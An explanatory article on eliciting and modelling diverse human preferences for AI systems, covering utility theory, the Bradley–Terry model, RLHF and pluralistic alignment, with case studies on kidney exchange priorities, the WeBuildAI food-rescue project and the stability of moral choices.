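# Eliciting and modelling diverse user values for AI systems

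## Preferences, objectives and trade-offs: the basic concepts

People use AI systems for different ends and judge the results by different standards. For example, they differ on how long an answer should be and on whether medical advice should be blunt or include warnings. Preference elicitation means finding out what people want by asking them questions or recording their choices. Preference modelling uses this information to build a mathematical model that predicts further choices. Developers then use the model to train an AI system or to steer a finished one. Most of these concepts are older than language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Economists and decision analysts developed them for problems such as buying a house or choosing a site for an airport. AI researchers adopted the vocabulary and face several of the same difficulties.

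### Utility functions

In this literature, a preference is a comparison in which a person either prefers one option to another or is indifferent between the two. A utility function assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for more preferred options. If a tenant prefers flat A to flat B and flat B to flat C, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent her preferences, and so do 100, 7 and 0.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a person's preferences over a finite set of options can be represented by a utility function exactly when they are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the person ranks one above the other or counts them as equal. Someone who cannot decide how two options compare does not meet this condition. Preferences are transitive if a person who finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good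 as C, also finds A at least as good as C. Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, gives the example of someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to hot chocolate, and hot chocolate to tea. No utility function can represent these preferences, because the utility of tea would have to be both higher and lower than that of hot chocolate.

The best-known argument that preferences ought to be transitive is the money pump. A stamp collector with circular preferences over three stamps will pay 10 cents for each swap to a stamp she likes better, and after three swaps she owns the stamp she began with and is 30 cents poorer. Real people's preferences may not be transitive. Someone choosing among three cars might compare the first pair on speed, the second on safety and the third on looks, and end up with circular preferences. Some philosophers see nothing irrational in that.

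The numbers 3, 2 and 1 show only the order of a person's preferences. To measure how much more a person likes one option than another, decision theorists use lotteries. Suppose someone likes a holiday in Cardiff best, Bangkok second and Amsterdam least, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. But the choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, so two people may have identical utilities even though one longs for Cardiff and the other only minds it less than the alternatives. Adding up different people's utilities therefore requires a further assumption about how their scales compare, and this assumption cannot be inferred from their choices.

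### Several attributes, and what a weight means

Most options differ in more than one respect. The standard model scores each attribute separately and adds the scores:

U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Each u runs from 0 for the worst level of its attribute to 1 for the best, and the weights w add up to 1. *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* (Smith and Dyer, 2021) cites a study for the US Air Force that used this additive form to rate 43 concepts for future systems on 134 attributes.

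With three or more attributes, an additive utility function exists if and only if the trade-offs among any group of attributes do not depend on the levels of the others. This condition can easily fail. A buyer might pay a good deal extra for a house near a swimming pool, but much less if there is already a park nearby, because either one gives her somewhere to exercise. The trade-off between price and pool then depends on the park. Morton, who gives the park and pool example, suggests replacing those two attributes with access to exercise, which is what the buyer cares about. With only two attributes, there are no other attributes for the trade-off to depend on, so theorists use a different test, in which indifference between certain pairs of options must imply indifference between a further pair. This test can also fail, for example when a buyer would use more floor space for parties if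 she had money left over, but would just have more to clean if she had spent everything on the house.

Weights come from questions about indifference. Take a tenant choosing among flats with rents from 800 to 1,200 euros a month and commutes from 60 down to 20 minutes, and assume that every euro and every minute counts the same within its range. An analyst describes a flat at 800 euros with a 60-minute commute and asks how high the rent of a flat with a 20-minute commute could go before the tenant would no longer prefer it. She answers 1,000: she would pay 200 more for the shortest commute. The first flat scores 1 on rent and 0 on commuting. The second scores 0.5 on rent, since 1,000 is halfway between the extremes, and 1 on commuting. Because she is indifferent, the totals must be equal:

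w(rent) × 1 + w(commute) × 0 = w(rent) × 0.5 + w(commute) × 1

The weight on commuting is therefore half the weight on rent. Since the two weights add up to 1, they are 2/3 for rent and 1/3 for commuting.

Suppose more expensive flats come on the market, so that rents now run from 800 to 1,600 euros. The tenant would still pay 200 euros more for the short commute, but a rent of 1,000 is now a quarter of the way from best to worst and scores 0.75. The same equation now gives weights of 0.8 for rent and 0.2 for the commute. A weight is therefore meaningful only for the range it was calculated from. If an analyst kept the old weights with the new range, the model would imply that the tenant would pay 400 euros for the short commute, twice what she said.

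People do not make this adjustment well on their own. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) reviews experiments that measured it on an index from 0, meaning no adjustment to the range, to 1, meaning full adjustment. Two of them found averages of about 0.34. The result also depends on how people are asked. In a 1995 experiment by Fischer, direct ratings of importance scored only 0.12, while trade-off questions like the one about rent scored between 0.63 and 0.78. Swing weighting, which asks people which jump from worst to best level they would value most, scored 0.62.

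Such an error can change the decision. Monat gives the example of a buyer who assigns price a weight of 0.7 and compares three cars costing $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. Rescaling stretches the trivial $200 gap over the whole range from 0 to 10, so the cheapest car wins easily, although the most expensive is better on fuel economy, performance and style. If the buyer corrects the weights only partly, to an index of 0.62, the cheapest car still wins narrowly, by 5.07 points to 4.94. With full correction, the most expensive car wins by a wide margin.

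Scores within a single attribute can also be wrong. Smith and Dyer imagine a person who values a life by its quality multiplied by the square root of its length, with quality running from 0.2 to 1. Asked for the level of quality halfway between worst and best, she would naturally say 0.6. But the additive model that fits her preferences adds logarithms, and on that scale the halfway point is about 0.45. An analyst who takes 0.6 as the halfway point and adds up the scores may rank her options in the wrong order, even though the person answered honestly and her preferences meet the condition for additivity.

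### Objectives and the Pareto front

When the options are versions of an AI system, the attributes become objectives. An objective is one quality that developers ask a system to increase, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. Suppose a company has four versions of an assistant, with invented scores out of 10:

| Version | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Total, weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Total, weights 0.8 and 0.2 |
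|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 6.0 | 7.8 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| C | 4 | 9 | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| D | 6 | 5 | 5.5 | 5.8 |

Version B beats version D on both objectives, so someone who cares only about those objectives has no reason to pick D. For each of A, B and C, no other version is better on one objective without being worse on the other, so these three make up the Pareto front.

Choosing among them takes a judgment about how much each objective counts. Scalarisation turns the scores on several objectives into one number. It is linear when it multiplies the scores by weights and adds them, as in the last two columns, and the list of weights is the weight vector. Here B wins as long as the weight on helpfulness lies between 0.4 and about 0.67; above that A wins, and below it C. (Some fronts also contain options that no weighted sum ever selects.)

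In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, engineers usually do the scalarisation before training starts. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) criticise this practice in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, using the example of a reservoir whose operator wants electricity, irrigation water and a low risk of floods. An engineer assigns a weight to each, trains the controller, looks at what it does, and changes the weights until the behaviour seems acceptable. The result may be far from the best available, because the engineer has tried only a few weightings and doubling the reward for electricity may not double the electricity produced. Their more serious objection is that the engineer ends up deciding the trade-off between floods and crops, which belongs to a government or to the people around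 the reservoir. Hayes and colleagues would rather compute a range of policies (rules by which the system acts) and let the decision makers choose after seeing the outcomes.

### From choices to scores

Few people can state a weight vector for helpfulness and harmlessness, but almost anyone can read two responses and pick the better one. The Bradley–Terry model connects such choices to scores. If option A has score a and option B has score b, then

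P(A chosen over B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

where exp(a) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power a. Equal scores give 50%. A lead of 1 gives A a 73% chance of being chosen, and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

Dividing top and bottom by exp(a) turns the formula into 1 / (1 + exp(b − a)), which contains only the difference between the scores. Scores of 3 and 2 therefore predict the same choices as scores of 103 and 102. A score of 3 carries no information by itself, so it cannot show whether a response is good or merely better than a bad alternative. The model also assumes a probabilistic form of transitivity, in which A must usually beat C if A usually beats B and B usually beats C. It does not specify where the probabilities come from. A figure of 73% could describe one hesitant person who picks A about three times in four, or a group in which 73% always pick A and the rest never do.

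### RLHF and the average preference

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies this formula to language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic procedure in three steps.

1. Developers train a language model to follow instructions.
2. They collect human judgments, typically choices between two responses to the same prompt, and train a reward model on them. The reward model is a second model that takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a score. Training adjusts it until the Bradley–Terry formula gives the recorded choices as high a probability as possible.
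3. They train the first model by reinforcement learning to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. What changes is the policy, which for a language model means the probabilities with which it produces responses.

The third step also penalises the policy for moving away from the starting model. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) expresses the goal as maximising the expected score minus this penalty, with a number β setting the penalty's strength. Developers need the penalty because the reward model only approximates human judgment, and a policy optimised too strongly for its scores will exploit the reward model's mistakes. RLHF made ChatGPT possible, but it is now one part of a longer training process. In Lambert's account, it handles matters of style and taste that are hard to quantify, while newer methods train models on problems whose answers a computer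 can check.

Step two averages people's preferences. In the standard set-up, the reward model receives the prompt and the response but no information about who made the choice, so it has to give each response one score for everybody. Suppose 100 people compare a short answer with a long one, and 60 choose the short one. The best-fitting scores differ by the logarithm of 60/40, about 0.41, in favour of the short answer. These scores still reflect the 60/40 split, but step three exaggerates it. Under the goal just described, the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(score/β). If the starting model gave the two answers equally often and β is 0.1, the trained model gives the short answer about 98% of the time, even though 40 of the 100 people preferred the long one.

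Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that pooling preferences treats human variation as noise when it is information. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), a study of AI in organisations, similarly argues that a model that learns from pooled preferences may encode a consensus that no particular organisation holds.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three aims for a model. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) illustrate them with the question of whether a city should expand car-free streets. In their invented population, 50% want a broad expansion, 30% want an expansion with exemptions, and 20% want no change.

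A model with Overton pluralism presents the range of reasonable views. Its answer would lay out all three positions, however many people hold each one. The name comes from the Overton window, a political science term for the ideas that the public regards as acceptable. Somebody has to decide which views count as reasonable, and a careless choice produces false balance, where the model presents a fringe view as equal to a well-supported one.

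Steerable pluralism means faithfully following a stated perspective. If the user asks for an answer that puts access for people with limited mobility first, the model reasons from that priority and might favour an expansion with exemptions. A model given the label of a group can fall back on a stereotype instead, and its final answers may not reveal this. *Whose Alignment?* found that, in one of the domains it examined, models had similar output accuracy but differed widely in how well their decision process matched the organisation's.

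A model with distributional pluralism matches how often views occur in a population. If it were asked the question many times, half its answers would favour broad expansion, 30% exemptions and 20% the present rules. This suits a researcher simulating a survey more than a person seeking advice, since the answer would depend on chance and harmful opinions would appear as often as people hold them. It also requires a choice of population, and a model can match that population well overall while matching groups within it badly. Wu and Bodhwani construct a case with two groups of equal size, one picking an option 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps these rates gets both groups badly wrong but still reproduces the overall rate of 50% exactly.

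Researchers disagree on whether fitting a model to a single user belongs under this heading. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalisation as a form of steerable pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani treat it as a related but separate problem, because predicting one user's preferences well does not show that a system represents disagreement in a wider population. They seem right to keep the evidence for the two claims separate, even if the techniques overlap.

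### Conflict within a person, between people and over time

In the example of the short and long answers, the short one won 60 of 100 comparisons. If the data do not record who made each choice, this result has several possible explanations. Everyone may want both brevity and detail and only slightly prefer one or the other. Alternatively, 60 people may firmly want short answers and 40 firmly want long ones. It may also be that the same people wanted long answers in spring and short ones by autumn. A single reward model cannot distinguish these cases, though they need different remedies.

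The tenant who wants a low rent and a short commute has an internal conflict, which a weight vector can resolve if her trade-offs are stable and the analyst asks about them properly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) represents both this kind of conflict and conflict between people as a list of rankings, one for each aspect of a decision or one for each person. But a method that suits one kind of conflict may not suit the other. Majority voting is a natural way to combine the wishes of people planning a holiday together because each of them counts equally, but that reason doesn't justify giving the cost, beauty and fire safety of a building one vote each.

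When users disagree, averaging their weights can select a version that none of them likes best. Suppose one user of the assistants in the table above puts a weight of 0.9 on helpfulness and another puts 0.9 on harmlessness. The first is best off with version A and the second with version C, but their average weights of 0.5 and 0.5 select version B. If the company can offer only one version, B may be a decent compromise, since neither user ranks it last. If it can offer several, choosing B for both leaves them worse off than they need to be.

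Unlike the other two problems, change over time breaks the assumption that each person has one fixed set of preferences to find. Hayes and colleagues point out that a system trained on a single fixed reward needs retraining or updating when its user's priorities shift, whereas one with policies for different weightings can switch between them. But someone first has to notice the shift. A tenant who would pay 200 euros for the short commute in March and 50 in June may have started working from home, or she may have answered carelessly on one of the two occasions. The analyst has to repeat the question more than once to tell whether her preferences have changed.

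## Kidney exchange: setting priorities from the public's pairwise choices

Many people who need a kidney transplant know someone willing to donate, but about 40% of living donors are medically incompatible with the person they want to help. A kidney exchange swaps donors among patients in this position. The first exchanges took place in South Korea in 1991, and the Netherlands set up the first national programme in 2004, according to *Operational research approaches and mathematical models for kidney exchange* (Barkel, Colley and colleagues, 2025). Software usually chooses the swaps, and different sets of swaps can produce the same number of transplants but help different patients. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, tried to settle such ties with the judgments of ordinary people.

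### How an exchange works, and why ties occur

In the simplest exchange, the donor in each of two pairs gives a kidney to the other pair's patient. In longer cycles, each donor gives to the next pair's patient, and the last donor gives to the first pair's patient. Programmes typically limit cycles to two, three or four pairs because surgeons perform all the operations in a cycle at the same time, which makes long cycles hard to schedule. Operating at the same time prevents donors from backing out once their own patient has a kidney. Some exchanges also include chains, which start with a donor who has no patient of their own and gives to a stranger.

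The software lists every permitted cycle and chain and gives each one a variable x, which is 1 if the exchange goes ahead and 0 otherwise. It then looks for the values that produce the most transplants, with each pair in at most one exchange. If cycles may contain three or more pairs, no known method solves every large case quickly, but in practice exchange programmes solve theirs with integer programming, a standard technique for problems of yes-or-no decisions.

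Suppose a pool contains three pairs. In the first, the patient has blood type A and the donor type B. In the other two, the patient has type B and the donor type A. The first pair can swap with either of the others but not with both, since its donor will give only one kidney. Either swap produces two transplants and leaves one patient with type B waiting. If the software has no rule for choosing between these two patients, the result depends on technical details of the program. Barkel and colleagues cite work from 2025 showing that a solver may return some equally good solutions more often than others, so the choice is not even a fair lottery.

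Real programmes therefore use further criteria. According to Barkel and colleagues, Spain first maximises the number of transplants. Among the solutions that achieve this maximum, it prefers those with more separate exchanges, which keeps each exchange short, and then those with more fallback options in case a donor falls ill. Last, it compares the total scores attached to the individual transplants. In the United States, a committee sets such scores through a process that Freedman and colleagues call opaque and ad hoc. They wanted to show that researchers could derive the scores from a survey instead.

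### Choosing the attributes

Before asking people to compare patients, the researchers had to decide which facts about a patient to include. They recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant named four attributes that a kidney allocation policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Two researchers sorted the answers into categories and dropped those that the American system already used, such as medical compatibility.

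Age came first, with 80 mentions in favour and 10 against. Aspects of health that people regard as under a patient's control, such as diet and drug use, came second (53 to 5), and general health unrelated to kidney disease came third (44 to 9). Support then fell sharply, to 18 mentions for having dependents and 9 for a criminal record, and the researchers kept only the top three factors.

Letting participants supply the attributes reduces the researchers' influence, but the counts then depend on what comes to mind as well as on what people think relevant. The instructions gave age as an example, which probably raised its count. Freedman and colleagues also point out that 30 participants might have accepted criminal record as a criterion if someone had asked them directly. The count for dependents may be low for the same reason. In the choices that *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini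 and colleagues, 2025) takes from a later survey, most people favoured the patient with more dependents when the two patients were otherwise alike.

### From 8,092 choices to eight scores

For the second survey, the researchers reduced each attribute to two levels. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. This gives eight profiles and 28 possible pairs. A new group of 289 participants each judged all 28 pairs, choosing which of two fictional patients should receive a single kidney, for a total of 8,092 comparisons.

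Freedman and colleagues turned these into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. Their scores are the exponentials of those in the earlier formula, so one patient's chance of being chosen over another is the first patient's score divided by the sum of the two. The paper illustrates the fitting with three patients and 100 judgments on each pair. Patient a beats b 63 times and c 72 times, and b beats c 58 times. Only the ratios between scores matter, so a's score can be set to 1. Then b would need a score of 0.37/0.63, or about 0.59, to match the first result exactly, and c would need 0.28/0.72, or about 0.39, to match the second. But with those scores b should beat c about 60 times, not 58. Two adjustable scores cannot generally match three proportions exactly, so the fit is approximate. The best scores are 0.57 for b and 0.40 for c, which predict 64, 71 and 59 wins.

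The compromise follows a simple rule. At the best fit, each patient's predicted total of wins equals the observed total, here 135 for a, 95 for b and 70 for c. When every pair has the same number of judgments, as in the survey, the order of the scores is therefore always the order of the win totals. The eight profiles came out as follows:

| Age | Drinks before diagnosis | Other health problems | Comparisons won | Score |
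|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 a month | none | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 a month | skin cancer in remission | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30 | 5 a day | none | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 a month | none | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 a day | skin cancer in remission | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 a month | skin cancer in remission | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70 | 5 a day | none | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70 | 5 a day | skin cancer in remission | 6% | 0.003 |

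Drinking counted for more than cancer, since at either age a light drinker with cancer ranked above a heavy drinker without it. Age counted for more than drinking, but it did not always decide the ranking. A healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank ranked above a 30-year-old heavy drinker with cancer.

### Why a score is not the value of a life

The first profile's score is more than four times the second's. Under the formula, about 81% of people would therefore give the kidney to the first patient, but this does not mean that saving the first is four times as important.

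The scores measure how far people agree on an order, not how strongly they feel about it. Suppose a survey offered a choice between a patient aged 30 and one aged 31, and every respondent picked the younger one because they had to pick somebody. The best-fitting ratio between the scores would be infinite, although each respondent thought the age difference trivial. If a question split the public in half, the two scores would be equal, even if both halves felt that something very important was at stake.

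If the scores were treated as measures of value, a program that maximised the total score would save one patient of the first profile instead of one patient from each of the other seven, whose scores add up to only 0.48. Nobody in the survey had endorsed such a choice, because every question compared just two patients. Freedman and colleagues therefore thought it inappropriate to let the scores affect how many people receive a kidney.

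### Solving the problem twice

Their algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, Q, without using the profiles. It then solves the problem again, maximising the sum of the recipients' scores while requiring the solution to include at least Q patients. In the example with three pairs, it picks whichever of the two patients with blood type B has the higher-scoring profile. If it must choose between a cycle of three and a cycle of two, it chooses the cycle of three, whoever the patients are.

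The sizes of the scores can still matter in the second step, because a matching contains several patients. Suppose one matching helps a patient with the top-ranked profile and one with the bottom-ranked profile, and another helps two patients with the second-ranked profile. With the fitted scores, the first matching has the higher total, 1.003 to 0.472. The researchers also tried scores that kept the order but spaced the profiles evenly, from 1 down to 0.993. With these, the second matching has the higher total, 1.998 to 1.993.

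To test how much this matters and how the priorities affect patients, Freedman and colleagues simulated an exchange with daily matching over five years, running each version 20 times. Pairs joined and left the pool every day, and each planned match had a 50% chance of going ahead, since many matches fail in practice for medical or logistical reasons. The exchange matched about 62% of pairs with or without the priorities. The rate was about the same for every profile without the priorities, but with them, patients of the top profile were matched nearly twice as often as patients of the bottom one.

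Almost all of this effect fell on pairs whose patient has blood type O, whose donor has type AB, or both. Patients with type O can take a kidney only from a donor with type O, and donors with type AB can give only to patients with type AB. These pairs have few chances of a match, so losing a tie hurts them a lot. For all other pairs, the two algorithms produced roughly equal rates. The policy would therefore hardly affect a 70-year-old heavy drinker with an easy combination of blood types, while the same person with type O could lose much of their chance of a transplant. The survey questions did not mention blood type, so none of the respondents chose to place the burden on these pairs. Freedman and colleagues do not say whether the finding counts for or against setting priorities in this way.

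Replacing the fitted scores with the evenly spaced ones made very little difference, and other scores that kept the order gave similar results. This makes the method more robust, because the survey supports the order better than it supports the rest of the result. It also means that the statistical model contributed little here, because ranking the profiles by how often they won would have given the same order. The model would be more useful if different people answered different questions, since a profile could then win often just because it was compared with unpopular ones.

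### Drawing from the range of opinion

Because the algorithm uses a single set of scores, it always breaks the same tie in the same way. According to the formula, about 66% of people would prefer the healthy 70-year-old light drinker to the 30-year-old with both disadvantages, but the algorithm picks the older patient every time the choice is between only these two. RLHF exaggerated a majority in much the same way in the example of the short and long answers.

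Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, used the same survey data but kept the differences between respondents. The method comes from economics, where researchers use the Berry–Levinsohn–Pakes model to estimate what consumers want from products such as cars. It assumes that each person has a utility function of the form

U = β₁ × young + β₂ × light drinker + β₃ × no cancer + random error

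where each attribute is 1 if the patient has it and 0 otherwise. The weights β differ from person to person and follow a normal distribution, the bell curve extended to three dimensions. The fitting procedure looks for the centre and spread of this distribution that make the recorded choices most likely. It requires a single set of weights to account for all 28 choices of one respondent, and this allows it to tell a population of similar people from a divided one. If half the respondents looked only at age and half only at drinking, the original method would see a public that cared about both. The new one would find a wide spread of weights. But a normal distribution has only one peak, so it would still describe two opposed camps poorly.

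Whenever a new pair enters the simulated exchange, the algorithm draws one set of weights from the distribution and uses it to score every patient who could receive that pair's kidney. The weights represent a random member of the surveyed population, not the donor. As before, the algorithm uses the scores only to choose among solutions that maximize the number of transplants.

Freedman judged the results by donation rank, the position of the recipient's profile in the order given by the weights drawn for that donation. Rank 1 is the most favoured profile and rank 8 the least. Over 50 simulated runs, the median of the average rank was 3.24 for the new algorithm, 3.66 for the one with a single set of scores and 4.06 for the one that ignored profiles. All three matched about 62% of patients. The algorithm with a single set of scores matched almost every patient with the top profile, whereas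 the new algorithm's match rate for each profile was between those of the other two.

The advantage in rank is weak evidence that the method satisfies people better. The new algorithm maximises scores from the sampled utility functions, and the measure ranks its choices by those same functions, so it was almost certain to rank higher. A more demanding test would compare the matchings with the recorded choices of respondents whose answers were not used in the fitting.

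The simulations show that an exchange can give minority views some influence without losing transplants. Whether it should is a moral question. The method is in effect a lottery in which common opinions are more likely to be drawn, and so it applies distributional pluralism to decisions about patients. A 70-year-old heavy drinker has a better chance of a transplant than under a fixed order. But two similar patients may fare differently because the program happened to draw different weights, which a family might find hard to accept.

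### WeBuildAI: a model for each stakeholder

Developers can also build a separate model of each person and let the models vote, instead of pooling people's choices or sampling from them. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, did this with 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh. Shops and other donors call it when they have food about to expire, its staff choose an organisation to receive the food, and volunteers drive it there. The staff often chose whichever organisation was convenient, and 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations. Sending food where the need was greatest might mean longer drives for the volunteers.

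Over a year, the researchers worked with 23 participants: staff, volunteers, donors and employees of recipient organisations. They used earlier interviews with people involved in the service to choose the factors for the decision, including travel time, the neighbourhood's poverty rate and the time since the last donation. Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organisations should receive a donation, and a program estimated how much weight the person gave each factor. Many also wrote their own scoring rule. Fifteen then saw the estimated model and their own rule, with examples where the two gave different results, and chose the one that represented them better.

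Ten participants chose the model learned from their answers, and five chose the rule they had written themselves. *WeBuildAI* reports that the learned models correctly predicted an average of 83% of answers to 50 new questions, and the written rules 78%. One recipient chose his rule even though it was right 76% of the time and his learned model 90%, because he believed that policy should come from principles rather than case-by-case reactions.

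People's answers also depended on how they were asked. One staff member thought about daily operations when answering the paired questions and gave priority to travel time, but she put more emphasis on poverty and income when she wrote a rule. She eventually chose the learned model as more realistic, though her habits as a busy dispatcher are not obviously a better guide to her values than the rule she had considered.

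For each donation, every model ranks the possible recipients, and the system combines the rankings with the Borda rule, which gives more points for higher places. The participants also decided how much each group's votes should count. On average, they gave 46% of the weight to staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. With three staff members and six donors, each staff member had about eight times the influence of a donor. Even the donors mostly thought their own group should count least, since their part ends once the food leaves the building. A human dispatcher sees the top twelve recommendations and makes the final choice.

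The researchers tested the algorithm on 1,760 past donations. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if every organisation receives the same number of donations and 100 if one receives them all. The index was 68 for the dispatchers' actual decisions and 42 for the algorithm's. The algorithm also sent more food to poorer neighbourhoods and reduced the median distance from 6.15 to 5.5 miles. These were simulations in which the algorithm respected opening hours and the types of food each organisation accepted. Dispatchers may have faced other constraints that the records do not show, so part of the improvement might disappear in real use.

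The main advantage of this approach over the kidney study is that participants could inspect their models and reject them. The 289 people in the kidney survey never saw the scores their answers produced. But this approach takes far more work, with four or five sessions per person, and only 15 of the 23 participants completed all of them. Voting with these models also still produces one ranking, so a minority can lose every time, which is the problem that led Freedman to sample from a distribution. This matters more for a patient, who may not live to see another match, than for an organisation that misses one food donation and can receive the next.

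Training an individual model of this kind may not require many answers. Dickerson and colleagues used data from 132 people who each judged 40 pairs of kidney patients. A small neural network trained on 20 of a person's choices predicted the other 20 with an average accuracy of 82%. Language models from 2024 and 2025, given the same 20 choices as examples in their prompts, reached only 51% to 64%.

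### Who should be asked, and what

Freedman and colleagues advise against using their scores in a real exchange. Their participants may not have been representative of the public and were not told the prognosis for skin cancer in remission. Two levels per attribute are also too few for a real policy, which would have to cover patients aged 45 or 60. The researchers would want patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff to help set priorities.

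The researchers leave open how much influence doctors and the public should each have. Doctors know better than the public how long a transplanted kidney is likely to last in a patient with a given illness. But, as the researchers note, medical training does not seem to help much in judging how important it is that a patient has small children. In the follow-up paper, Freedman suggests that experts might correct the results of a public survey. This would work for factual mistakes, but the survey would have little point if experts could also overrule the public's values.

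It is hard to separate people's factual beliefs from their values using their choices alone, because people can make the same choice for different reasons. In interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), some participants took a patient's lifestyle as a sign of whether the patient would look after the new kidney. Others held past irresponsible conduct against the patient. Evidence that former heavy drinkers take good care of a transplant should change the minds of the first group but not the second. The 8,092 comparisons cannot show how many respondents reasoned in each way, so they cannot be used to predict how the public would respond to such evidence.

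Some of the people most affected are also hard to reach. Lee and colleagues did not include the people who eat the donated food, because these clients generally knew nothing about how it arrived and 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for them. Employees of the recipient organisations spoke for them instead. Nearly all the participants were white, which the researchers attribute to relying on volunteers. An open invitation is unlikely to correct the imbalance, because people who need donated food may have less time for a series of interviews than people who give it away.

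A survey can also exclude opinions by limiting the answers it permits. In the kidney survey, respondents had to choose one of the two patients. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) gave 15 similar questions to two groups. One group had to choose a patient, while the other could also choose to flip a coin and did so in 30% of its answers. People who were forced to choose picked the less popular patient 17% of the time. Among those who could flip a coin, the figure was 11% with coin flips left out and 23% with each flip counted as half a vote for each patient. Neither figure matches the forced-choice result, so an analyst with only forced choices cannot work out how many people would have preferred not to decide. This is a serious gap for a method that breaks ties, since some respondents may have thought that a coin should break them.

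*What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) takes the objection further and argues that collecting and combining individual preferences is not enough for democratic control of an algorithm. In the kidney study, for example, the second survey let respondents say which patient should come first, but not that the exchange should not rank patients by their drinking. The first survey did ask what a policy ought to ignore, and five answers named health-related behaviour. The researchers used these answers only to select attributes, so the objection had no further effect on the scores.

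## Kidney allocation: whether people's moral choices stay the same

Each of the 289 people in the kidney survey judged every pair of patients once. The scores fitted to their choices are only useful if the same people would have made much the same choices a week later, and a single survey cannot show whether they would. Psychologists often check this by giving the same people a questionnaire twice. Researchers who collect moral preferences for AI systems almost never do, according to *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), which reports such a check for kidney allocation.

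### The same questions for two weeks

Participants completed up to ten online sessions in two weeks. In each session, they saw 60 pairs of fictional patients and chose which patient in each pair should receive a single available kidney. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their attributes reordered to make the pairs harder to recognise. Three of these six were easy, and the other three required trade-offs between attributes. In one, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years, while patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependents, had waited three years and was obese.

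The samples were small. The first study recruited 30 people and analysed the 19 who had answered at least half the questions. The second recruited 82 and analysed 52.

Boerstler and colleagues asked people the same questions repeatedly and measured response instability, the share of a person's answers to a question that differ from the answer they gave more often. In the second study, it was at most 1% for the easy questions and 12% to 14% for the hard ones. Across both studies, they reported instability of around 10–18% for controversial questions. Only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time to all six questions.

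People are less consistent than these percentages suggest. If someone gives her usual answer 86% of the time, two of her answers chosen at random will differ about 24% of the time. Someone who tossed a coin at each of 20 repetitions would have an instability of only about 41%, because whichever patient came up more often would count as the usual answer.

Haste does not seem to be the main cause of the changes. On the question described above, people took an average of 13.7 seconds when they departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they did not. In the second study, participants also had to confirm each choice in a separate window, and they went back less than 2% of the time. The amount of information does not explain the changes either, because one of the easy questions involved differences on all five attributes, as the hard ones did.

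How close the two patients were in the person's own eyes was a better predictor of whether the answer changed. The researchers fitted Bradley–Terry weights to each participant's choices and calculated the gap between the patients' scores. On the hard questions, people with smaller gaps changed their answers more often (the correlation between gap and stability was 0.43). This is a problem for estimating weights, because close calls are the most informative questions. The tenant's weights for rent and commuting came from the point where she was indifferent between two flats, which is where people's answers are least reliable.

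### When the answers stay and the weights move

Repeated questions cover only a few cases. To study the rest, researchers fit a separate model to each session and compare the models' predictions for many pairs of patients. Model instability is how much these predictions disagree.

A person can have one kind of instability without the other. Suppose a participant cares only about years of life gained and dependents. In the first session she treats a dependent as worth two extra years, and in the second as worth four. Six repeated questions might come out like this:

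| Extra years for patient A | Extra dependents for patient B | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 | A | A |
| 10 | 2 | A | A |
| 20 | 3 | A | A |
| 1 | 1 | B | B |
| 2 | 3 | B | B |
| 5 | 2 | A | B |

She gives the same answer to five of the six questions even though the weight she puts on a dependent has doubled. Her answers can also change while her weights stay the same. If she always counts a dependent as two years, a patient with four extra years ties with a patient with two extra dependents, and her choice between them may vary from day to day.

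In the study by Boerstler and colleagues, models fitted to different sessions of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs, while models of different people agreed on 73% to 75%. Participants therefore seemed to agree with themselves only slightly more than with strangers. The comparison isn't quite fair because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions, which makes them less noisy than models based on a single session.

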